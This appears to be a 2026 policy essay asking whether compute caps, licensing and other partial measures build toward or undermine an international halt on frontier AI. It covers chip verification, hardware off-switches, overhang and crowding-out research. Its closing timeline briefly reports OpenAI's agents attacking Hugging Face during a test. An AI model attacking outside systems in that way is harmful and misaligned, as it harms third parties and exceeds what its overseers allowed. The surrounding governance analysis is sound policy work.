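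The first test may come in Europe, because the Commission can already order a model's withdrawal. In the United States, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the timing uncertain under a divided government. If Congress does create a licensing agency, and its testers can't tell whether a model like Astra is safe, the agency would exercise the power a halt needs by refusing a licence. Granting one would confirm Westover's prediction.

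## Whether compute caps build the verification a halt needs

Inspectors enforcing a compute cap only have to establish how much computation went into a model, which depends on chips, electricity and time, whereas a licensing agency has to judge whether the model is safe. MIRI's draft proposal for a halt also sets its limits in FLOP, so a government that can enforce a cap might seem to have most of what a halt requires. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that the tools for a halt can also support other ways of governing AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many methods for checking compliance with a treaty would also work for domestic rules.

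But a halt needs these tools to catch much smaller violations, and the results have to convince a rival government as well as the one that collects them.

### Counting computation

An inspector estimates the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time they spend on the run. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. If 10,000 of them achieve 40% of that speed, they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

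The inspector also has to know where one run ends and the next begins. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, described the company's models as essentially always in training. OpenAI used to stop training a model at a certain point. If training never stops, a company could divide it into monthly "runs" that each stay under the cap. To prevent this, the law would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including what went into the older model it was built on.

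Developers are also spending more computation on inference, which means running a model after its initial training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences depend heavily on where they use it. If a company lets its model think longer about customers' questions, the model may perform better without any more training, and inspectors enforcing a training cap won't see the change. If the company uses the model's answers to train a successor, the computation used to produce them could count toward a cap, but only if inspectors knew where the answers went.

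A halt could use the same arithmetic but would need these wider definitions. A total ban on training would be simpler to check. As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside users, so any training an inspector found would be a violation.

### Finding and registering chips

A cap gives governments a reason to record who owns AI chips. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that chips leave a long paper trail because they cost so much. Manufacturers and sellers keep records, and owners report chips to the tax authorities to deduct the cost. Krueger (2026) claims in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

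The missing 0.1% matters more for a strict halt than for a cap. It comes to 10,000 of every ten million chips. An owner running 10,000 H100s at full speed would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only about 28 hours to reach 10²⁴, where MIRI's prohibition begins. So even an excellent register could miss enough chips for someone to break a strict halt over a weekend. A halt could build on a cap's register but would have to add the small clusters that a cap can safely ignore.

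Location checks can show whether registered chips have moved. One method sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within 750 kilometres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, stresses that the software would confirm a chip's approximate position and nothing about the models it trains. A halt could reuse these checks unchanged, though they can't find a chip that never joined the system. If a registered chip stops replying, inspectors can at least start looking at its last known location.

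### Checking what chips are doing

Data-centre operators would report how they use their chips, and inspectors would compare the reports with what the chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this "compute accounting" and outlines ways to do it even when a data centre performs some operations twice.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full speed. If inspectors can account for 95% of these, about 3.9 × 10²⁵ remain unaccounted for. That is too few to break a cap of 10²⁶, but 39 times the limit in MIRI's draft. A verification method that works well for a cap could therefore fail for a halt.

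Human inspectors could fill some of the gap. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to AI companies. They could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This would require no new hardware, because the companies already run the monitoring systems. Inspectors could also check rules that have little to do with FLOP, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

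Whole-Lab Inspection is more useful for a halt than anything a simple cap requires. But it raises Carlsmith's worry that foreign inspectors could take home technical secrets, since existing methods and models would still be valuable during a halt.

### Convincing a rival

A government enforcing its own compute cap can inspect companies using its own staff and equipment it trusts. A rival state checking compliance also has to consider whether that government is helping a company cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore deals with problems that a domestic regulator could mostly ignore, such as how to search large numbers of chips for hidden backdoors and how to protect whistleblowers from their own state.

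It also describes a problem inspectors would face if they reran a sample of a data centre's declared work to see whether the results matched. A model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different runs, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied.

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), many AI companies already use software that detects forbidden requests to their models. Adding AI research to the list of forbidden uses would be fairly easy, but proving to external inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder.

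If neither side trusts the monitoring, governments have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states could show each other everything their chips are running or, as a last resort, switch them off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Anyone can check that a chip is off, but a country that switches its chips off loses the income from running its existing models. Better verification would reduce that loss, which would probably make a halt easier to agree on.

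Special chips might eventually do much of this work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents a design in which a chip stops working unless it has a current licence:

1. The chip generates a random number.
2. The licensing authority signs that number with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuits, and keeps working if the signature is genuine.
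4. The chip later generates a new number, so its owner can't reuse the old licence.

The design is for future generations of chips and would not affect those already in data centres. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that methods for enforcing rules through hardware remain "largely policy proposals" that engineers can't yet build. MIRI's drafters expect tamper-resistant chips to take two to five years.

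A cap could speed up this work by creating customers for such chips, but only some chips would suit a halt. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed chips whose rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, several states could set and update together. The designs would be open so that every state could examine them. If the United States instead installed chips that only its regulator controlled, China would have little reason to trust them, and a treaty might have to wait for replacements.

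### Secret sites and research on few chips

Chip monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that monitoring can't stop people from developing better algorithms in a secret data centre and then training a model there. Research can also be hard to detect because running an existing model takes relatively few chips. An unmonitored cluster too small to train a frontier model could still run a model that designs better training methods.

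People disagree about how easily someone could hide a training run. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), Anthropic considers training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that states could identify and monitor all the relevant facilities with little effect on consumer hardware. Fithian stresses the scale of frontier training, saying that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips and that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI.

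Much of this disagreement is about size. A project the size of Astra's would be difficult to hide, whereas a cluster of 100 chips could fit into an ordinary building. A halt that only forbids surpassing Astra is therefore much easier to check than one with MIRI's limits. But as algorithms improved, surpassing Astra would take fewer chips, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, as they would under MIRI's limits.

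### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Suppose that algorithms improve so that each year a given level of capability takes a third of the computation it took the year before. After three years it takes 1/27 as much. A company that stays within a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP can then build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

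MIRI's figure for the yearly factor is three, and in early 2025 Amodei guessed it was about four. The table also includes a hypothetical factor of ten, which might become realistic if AI systems took over most of the research. The last column shows how many H100s, running at full speed for 120 days, could match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieved at the start. At the start, that number is about 9,600.

| Yearly improvement | What a 10²⁶ FLOP run is worth after three years | Cap that would hold capability constant | H100s needed to match the original run |
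|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 360 |
| 4 times | 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 150 |
| 10 times | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | about 10 |

Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably find a secret project with 9,600 chips today, but might miss one with 360 chips in three years.

Lowering the cap each year would keep legal models at the same level of capability, but it wouldn't make a secret project any larger or easier to find. To keep secret projects large, governments would have to slow algorithmic progress. The cap might slow it somewhat by itself, since researchers who can't run large experiments may discover less. If it doesn't, a halt after three years of capped development would need much closer inspection than a halt today, because everyone would have better algorithms.

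This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed cap for long. It also weakens the idea that practice with a cap steadily brings a halt closer. Inspectors would learn and registers would improve, but the violations inspectors had to find would get smaller at the same time.

The forum post *AI breakout time* argues that limiting the size of each training run is a poor way to implement a pause. It proposes defining the limit by breakout time, which is how long a skilled team that broke the rules would need to reach a dangerous capability. Inspectors would have to re-estimate this whenever chips or algorithms improved. The estimate would be harder to agree on than a FLOP count, but it measures how long other countries have to respond, which a halt depends on.

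### How long a pause can last while chips accumulate

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that response time mathematically. In the main example, a leading country and a rival six months behind both pause frontier development but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. If the rival secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waited two years to resume, it would need only 5.74 months, although the gap between the two countries' models would not have changed.

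The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and resume its own work. To deter the rival, inspectors have to watch more closely, which costs more. In the model, cooperation can last only while the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

In the example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. It can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the pause isn't worth starting. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months.

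Gan's inputs are illustrative, so month 19 is not a reliable date to plan around. The monitoring cost also leaves out the risk of letting a rival see secrets, which may matter more in practice. But supporters of partial measures can use the model to state their case precisely. If experience with a cap halved the cost of monitoring, a later pause could last 13 months longer.

It also shows that a rival could cancel that gain by matching the leader's computing power. If the rival does so but remains six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A cap that lets a lagging country keep building data centres could therefore make a later halt harder to maintain. This somewhat supports Amodei's wish to limit China's supply of chips, at least if China would still join the agreement afterwards.

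### The overhang objection

The objection from 2023 that progress might jump after a pause applies to caps too. During a cap, companies may accumulate an overhang, a stock of computing power that they can't use for large training runs until the cap ends, when they can use it all at once. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, companies would have 64 times as much after three years. With algorithms 27 times better, they could do the equivalent of about 1,700 times as much training.

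*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has warned of this danger after an international agreement, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire. It then models a 12-month pause during a takeoff, a period of rapid AI progress, and assumes that computing power keeps growing throughout the pause. The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk at each moment.

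A pause at the start of the takeoff adds 0.028 to the hazard, because people keep using the existing model while they wait. It later removes 0.201, because developers know more about safety when they build the dangerous models. The net reduction of 0.173 would multiply the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1.19. A pause that begins later helps less, because the model in use during the wait is already more dangerous. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the total risk.

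So an overhang doesn't necessarily make a pause harmful, but this result depends on assuming that moving twice as fast is twice as dangerous per month. If a sudden burst of progress is more dangerous than that, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit.

Supporters of a cap can correctly reply that a limit on training runs needn't leave chips idle, because companies can use them to serve customers. But companies could later switch those chips to training, so the overhang remains. A better answer is to raise the cap gradually or to limit the production of chips that can train models. A government that fears a rush to train models when the cap ends could also keep it in place, and the cap might then become the beginning of a halt. The same fear could make governments reluctant to adopt a cap at all.

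### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, Krueger among them, published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. They want to stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years while people go on using existing ones. Their plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided that each can confirm the other is pausing. It has four main parts:

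1. Manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. Governments find and register the existing chips, and inspectors verify that nobody is using them for training.
3. Factories make inference-only chips, which run approved models but can't practically train new ones.
4. As the new chips become available, governments phase out the old ones.

Separate chips for training and inference are plausible because the two tasks strain hardware differently. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) explains that generating text with a language model takes a lot of memory but little arithmetic. During generation, the arithmetic units in an ordinary AI chip run at less than 10% of capacity. A chip with plenty of memory and fewer arithmetic units could therefore run models well for customers but train them poorly.

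Manufacturers could go further and build a single approved model into a chip's circuits. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article that shares three authors with the working paper, notes that such chips already exist. They sell poorly because new models soon make them obsolete, but a pause would remove that problem. The article also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could do declared work on chips that can train models.

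The plan relies on a few hard-to-replace companies. The Dutch firm ASML alone supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets their mirrors from one German company. The governments that control these suppliers could stop new training chips from being made. Unlike an ordinary cap, this would also prevent a growing overhang, because any chips still produced would be no use in a renewed race.

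However, the paper acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, training would take about 59,000 times less computation after ten years, and two chips could do what took 100,000 for Astra. For the same training to still require more than 1,000 chips, efficiency would have to grow by an average factor of less than about 1.6 per year. A secret project aiming to go well beyond Astra would need more chips, and a shortage of training hardware would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms. But if progress stayed anywhere near its present speed, the hardware restrictions would fail long before the ten years were over.

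Inference-only chips could also contribute to that progress. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, says the chips would prevent recursive self-improvement that works by training new models. But an approved model could still help people invent more efficient algorithms, which someone with hidden training chips could use. The approval process would have to exclude models that are good at AI research, or inspectors would have to watch how people use them.

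The Mint article also warns that a pause might fail if governments didn't count existing chips carefully enough or if leaders lost patience, and that inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. It adds that companies whose models were already approved could become monopolists, since nobody could train a competitor, and might then lobby to keep the pause in place after it had served its purpose. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be finding the political will.

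Fithian says the verification tools are still under development. They would matter most in the plan's early years, while the world still runs on chips that can train AI models. An earlier compute cap could help by leaving governments with a register and some experience of checking data centres. Once inference-only chips had replaced the old ones, much of that monitoring would be unnecessary, and inspectors would concentrate on factories and hidden stocks.

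### What a trial between rivals could settle

*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that even Amodei, who proposes an agreement with China, concedes that the two countries may not be able to verify one. Further theoretical work is unlikely to settle whether they can, but the two governments could test it. The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

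A trial could begin with a few data centres in each country. The operators would declare their chips and promise to stay under a training limit for three months. Each government would secretly arrange some violations at its own sites, such as a disguised training run or a missing rack of chips, and the other's inspectors would try to find them. Both sides would record how many violations the inspectors found, how quickly they found them, how often they raised false alarms and what secrets they learned.

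The trial would need many violations to be convincing. If inspectors found ten out of ten, their true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Thirty out of thirty would raise that minimum to about 90%. The violations would also have to vary in size, because a method that always detects a run of 10²⁶ FLOP may never detect one of 10²⁴.

Rival countries are unlikely to reveal how they search for secret sites, but each could test its methods at home. One agency could hide clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips, and another could look for them using only the records and legal powers that a cap provides. If the second agency found only the largest cluster, a cap would have prepared that country for a halt with limits near today's frontier, but not for one with limits as low as MIRI's.

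## What studies show about small steps and support for large ones

Inspectors can practise finding hidden chips, but nobody can run a drill to test whether a compute cap reduces support for a halt. The nearest evidence comes from psychologists, who have studied since the 1960s how taking a small step changes people's willingness to take a larger one. Economists and political scientists have asked similar questions about governments. Hardly any of this research was about AI.

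### Small favours and larger ones

In a study published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom the researchers had asked two weeks before to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and it is part of the basis for hoping that a weak AI law will make a strong one easier to pass.

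Most later experiments found a much smaller effect. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Arthur Beaman and colleagues, 1983), a meta-analysis, found a weak average effect, and in some experiments people who had a small request first were less likely to agree to the large one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) put the correlation at 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all the people in an experiment agree to the large request, that correlation means about 58% of those who had a small request first agree, compared with 42% of the rest. The method worked only when the request was for a good cause, which supporters of a halt would consider it to be.

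The most recent estimate, from *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), is somewhat higher. The paper combined 37 results from experiments with requests to help others and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). With an effect of that size, the average person who had received a small request would be more willing to help than about two thirds of those who hadn't. The experiments were small, with 96 people on average, and unpublished failures may have inflated the estimate.

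Ferguson and colleagues also looked at more than 100 results in which people did, remembered or imagined one good deed and then had the chance to do another, without escalating requests. The first deed's average effect on the second was close to zero, so the foot-in-the-door effect may depend on someone asking for a favour and then for a bigger one. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes the effect to several processes working together, including commitment, a wish to be consistent, and people's tendency to infer what they are like from what they have done.

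Most of these processes don't apply to a voter who reads that parliament has passed a licensing law, because the voter hasn't agreed to anything. They do apply to a person who signs a petition for safety testing and later gets an email about a halt. They might also apply to a legislator who voted for the first law and has to decide on the second. Dillard and colleagues found that the delay between the two requests made no difference, which is mildly encouraging, although laws are usually years apart.

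The same meta-analysis covered the opposite method: making a large request, being refused, and then asking for less. This worked about as well as starting small (a correlation of 0.15), but only if the smaller request followed quickly. Calls for a halt might make licensing easier to pass in the same way, as the radical flank effect would predict.

### A mild policy can weaken support for a strong one

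Foot-in-the-door experiments compare small and large favours. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments that are closer to the dispute over AI, on how a mild policy affects support for a strong one. In most of them, the strong policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions, and the mild one was a default that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

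In some experiments, people imagined they were policymakers. One group could adopt the tax or do nothing, while another could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither. In other experiments, everyone decided on both policies, but the order varied. The researchers also tested a second pair of policies, a larger social security programme and a default that enrols workers in a pension plan.

| Strong policy and setting | People compared | Support without the mild policy, or before it | Support with the mild policy, or after it |
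|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed, repeated | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| The same tax, offered with a pension default | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Larger social security, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, policy-school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
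| Larger social security, policy-school graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Whenever the two policies addressed the same problem, support for the strong one was 8 to 19 percentage points lower, an effect social scientists call crowding out. Four of these differences were too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, but all were in the same direction. Across the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations. An unrelated policy made no difference, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

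Considering the tax first, however, did little to change support for the default. If AI policy works the same way, legislators who debate a halt before licensing would lose little support for licensing, while the usual order of debating licensing first could considerably reduce support for a halt.

The final experiment tested two ways of removing the effect. Support for the tax rose from 60% to 72% when people were told that the default would reduce emissions only slightly, and to 73% when they were told that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Neither statement significantly reduced support for the default. People tended to think, wrongly, that the default worked at least as well as the tax. But offering the default also reduced support for the tax among people who knew the tax was better, so wishful thinking about a cheap solution probably played a part.

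These numbers give a rough idea of how much a partial AI measure might weaken demand for a halt. In the earlier illustration, demand had a 30% chance of becoming strong enough and the machinery had a 20% chance of being ready, so the chance of a halt was 6%. The largest effect in the table, from 45% to 26%, is a fall of about 42%. If the chance of strong demand fell by the same proportion, it would drop to about 17%. A measure that also doubled the chance of the machinery being ready would still raise the chance of a halt to about 7%, but one that added nothing to readiness would lower it to 3.5%. On this evidence, the main concern is popular partial measures that do nothing to make the machinery ready.

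The calculation assumes that demand rises and falls smoothly with support, but politics often has thresholds. In one of the experiments that varied the order of the policies, support for the carbon tax and for larger social security both fell from a majority to a minority, and a fall like that could defeat a bill.

### When people think they have done enough

Other researchers have studied whether people who do something about a problem themselves want less from the government. For *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people about four years after a Japanese campaign to save electricity following the Fukushima accident. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, half of them ticked off the ways they had saved energy, and the rest got either a description of the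 campaign without the checklist or nothing about it.

People who filled in the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't seen it before. Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with only one, very easy action had no effect. Werfel concluded that people oppose further measures when they feel they have already done enough.

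If voters judge AI laws in this way, a law that everyone recognises as small would do little harm to support for larger ones, but a law that looked like a complete answer would do more, however little it achieved. Announcing that AI is now under control would therefore be more damaging than the law itself.

Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result from New Zealand. Among 1,846 owners of small rural properties, reading about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste lowered support for climate policy in agriculture, compared with reading nothing. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the carbon-tax experiments, suggest that limited attention is the cause. In five further experiments, people who first saw a list of things individuals could do then proposed more individual actions as solutions and rated changes to laws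 and institutions as less effective.

But many studies find no such effect. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined experiments on whether one green act changes the next. People's intentions to do another green act rose by 0.17 standard deviations, but their actual behaviour and their support for policies barely changed, falling by 0.03 and 0.01. *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) updated this with 38 studies of 26,613 people. It estimated effects of 0.15 for intentions and 0.01 for behaviour, and couldn't rule out zero for either.

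Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested whether individual solutions crowd out support for systemic ones. They studied 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students, and then about 625 members of the Australian public. In the last experiment, one group rated eight things individuals could do about energy, another rated eight government policies, and a third took a science quiz. Support for government action was much the same in all three groups. Participants mostly thought the two approaches went together.

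One reason for the disagreement may be who bears a policy's costs. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for policy, and does so only under certain conditions, including that the policy's costs appear to fall on individuals rather than industry. A halt's most obvious costs would fall on AI companies and their investors, and under MIRI's draft people could keep using existing models. This suggests that crowding out might be weaker for a halt than for a carbon tax, at least until companies persuaded people that a halt would deprive them of better medicine or higher wages.

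Most of the null results also concern private acts, such as insulating a house or giving up beef, and a household can do little about superintelligence. The 2019 experiments set one government policy against another, as the dispute over AI does, so they deserve more weight here than the larger body of work on personal behaviour. They also found crowding out more consistently than the other studies did.

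To keep small steps from weakening support for large ones, Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends that campaigners present small acts as steps toward a larger goal. The 2019 result on honest information supports a blunter approach, in which a group backs a transparency law and says plainly that the law won't prevent superintelligence. But other people will describe the law too, and the minister who passed it has good reason to call it a solution.

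### Regional trade deals and a global one

Economists have debated since the early 1990s whether regional trade agreements are "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for worldwide free trade. This question closely resembles the one about partial AI slowdowns, and it concerns decisions that governments make.

Philip Levy's *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements* (1997) models a country that votes first on a regional deal and later on a global one. Trade with similar countries gives people a wider choice of goods without changing their wages much. Global trade offers still more choice but can push some wages down. A voter who already gets most of that choice from the regional deal may decide that the rest isn't worth the risk of lower wages.

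The table gives made-up values to the voter whose vote decides the result. Having no deal is worth 0.

| Value of the regional deal | Value of the global deal | If the country votes only on the global deal | If it votes on the regional deal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Global deal passes | Both pass |
| 7 | 5 | Global deal passes | Regional deal passes and blocks the global one |
| 3 | −2 | Global deal fails | Regional deal passes; global deal still fails |

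The regional deal doesn't save a global deal that would otherwise have failed in any row of the table. Levy proved that this holds generally in his model, where a regional deal can reduce political support for a global one but never increase it. In the case of AI, the regional deal corresponds to pacing and the global deal to a halt. A government that would accept a halt if the only alternative were an unrestricted race might refuse it once pacing was available, because pacing offers some safety and still allows new products.

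Levy's result depends on the value of the global deal staying the same, but supporters of the stepping-stone view expect a partial measure to change it. If two years of inspections under a compute cap made it much easier to catch cheating, a halt worth −2 to a government might become worth 4. The government would then vote for the halt it had previously refused, because the partial deal is worth only 3. Levy's model therefore describes the pressure effect well for a measure that builds no capacity, but poorly for one that builds a lot.

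Studies of real tariffs disagree. Nuno Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, examined American tariff cuts after the Uruguay Round, the global trade negotiations that ended in 1994. The United States cut tariffs less on goods it already imported from favoured partners on special terms than on similar goods it didn't. It was using the special terms to obtain those partners' cooperation on other matters, and lower tariffs for everyone would have made the terms less valuable to them.

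Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization toward Nonmembers?*, found the reverse in ten Latin American countries between 1990 and 2001. When a country lowered its tariff in an industry for a regional partner, it tended to lower that tariff for outsiders afterwards. The exception was customs unions, whose members set a common tariff for outsiders.

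Both findings can be right. If a country with high tariffs lets in only its neighbour's goods duty-free, it may buy from the neighbour even when another country sells for less. It can reduce that loss by lowering tariffs for everyone. In that case, the partial deal was costly to keep unchanged, so governments extended it. In the American case, the partial deal gave its members a privilege that a wider deal would have eroded.

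An AI agreement among democracies could help or hinder a global halt. If it let China catch up, its members would have a strong reason to bring China in or abandon the agreement. If it protected their companies from lawsuits or new competitors, those companies would have a reason to defend it against anything stricter.

### Climate laws that created their own supporters

Political scientists who study climate policy are more optimistic about starting small. Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, argue that governments should begin with support for clean technology and raise the price of carbon later. Subsidies make solar and wind power cheaper. They also help create companies and jobs in clean energy, and those companies and their workers benefit from a higher carbon price and lobby for it.

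*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, by Michael Pahle, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues (2018), applies the idea to Germany and California. It describes obstacles to strict policy, such as high costs, opposition from established industries, weak institutions and the fear that other countries will do nothing. An early policy is useful if it lowers one of these obstacles for the next policy.

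These are case studies, so they don't estimate the size of the effect, and both places they cover ended up with fairly strict policies. Texas required electricity companies to add renewable power in 1999 and became the largest producer of wind power in the United States, but it has never put a price on carbon. Australia adopted a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later. Early policies can create supporters for later ones, but too few to get those policies passed or keep them in place.

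The mechanism also depends on someone profiting from the stricter policy, as a solar company does when coal becomes expensive. AI licensing would mainly create businesses for auditors, testers and compliance lawyers, who need a steady supply of new models to examine. They might well lobby for tougher audits, but a halt would end much of their work. Makers of inference-only chips or monitoring equipment would be better allies, since a halt would increase their sales. Government inspectors would also be better allies, since a halt would give them more to do.

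This is a reason to choose partial measures by whom they would employ. By that test, a compute cap with inspections and special hardware is more promising than a rule that pays private firms to certify each new model.

### From survey answers to government decisions

In most of these experiments, students or members of the public answered hypothetical questions for little or no pay. A president deciding on a halt would face company lobbyists, military advisers and a rival who might cheat. None of the psychological experiments includes a rival, yet a government could lose interest in a halt because of something China did, whatever its own voters thought about licensing.

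Expertise doesn't seem to prevent crowding out, though. The policy-school graduates in the 2019 experiments were 47 on average, and just over half had held a job that involved influencing public policy. The effect appeared in that half too, for both the carbon tax and social security. This is the best available reason to think that officials might react as the public does, but it comes from answers to a questionnaire rather than decisions made in office.

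Public opinion matters to a halt mainly because it affects what politicians can do. A halt would probably need support that lasts for years, but nearly all of the experiments measured opinion within minutes. The effects would hardly matter if they faded by the following week, but they could matter more than the experiments suggest if news coverage renewed them every few months.

### An experiment that would test this for AI

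No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether hearing about an AI law changes support for a pause or a ban. The opinion polls of 2026 record how many people want one, but not what they would have wanted if their government had passed a different law. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by dividing people at random into five groups:

- The first reads nothing about AI laws.
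- The second reads that the government now licenses frontier models.
- The third reads the same, and that the licensing rules wouldn't prevent anyone from building superintelligence.
- The fourth reads the same as the second, and that the law is a first step toward an international halt.
- The fifth reads about an unrelated technology law, perhaps one on children's use of social media.

Everyone would then read the same description of a global halt and say whether they supported it. If support were lower in the second group than in the first and fifth, licensing would be crowding out support for the halt. If support recovered in the third group, campaigners could avoid that loss by being frank about the law's limits. Higher support in the fourth group than in the first would be the clearest evidence for the stepping-stone view.

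To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%, each group would need about 1,560 people, or 7,800 in all. The researchers should also offer people the chance to send a message to their representative, because people may not act on opinions that take no effort to state. They should ask again after three months. A second version for legislators and their staff would be more informative about governments but much harder to recruit for. With 300 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

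Even in a good experiment, participants have to read about a law they might otherwise never hear of. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, offers a more realistic test. Researchers could interview the same people before and after that date, in New York and in a similar state without such a law, and ask whether they had heard of it. If hardly anyone had, the law could still affect demand for a halt through legislators and journalists, but not by reassuring the public.

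## What the partial measures of 2026 did to demands for a halt

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI throughout 2026 while companies and governments announced a series of partial measures, though nobody ran a controlled experiment. If partial measures weaken demands for a halt, support for a halt should have dropped after some of these announcements, or politicians should have cited the measures as reasons to do no more. If partial measures are steps toward a halt, people should have responded by asking for more.

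### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | During a test, OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. Employees of AI companies publish their letter asking for the means to slow AI development. |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence. |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic. In Britain, Alex Sobel introduces his bill. |
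| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing. |
| 21 September | Led by Finland and Norway, 22 countries declare that AI must stay under human control. |
| 22 September | At the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres calls for "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejects any international scheme to govern it. |
| 23 September | Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, brief the UN Security Council. Sanders and Casar formally introduce their bill. |
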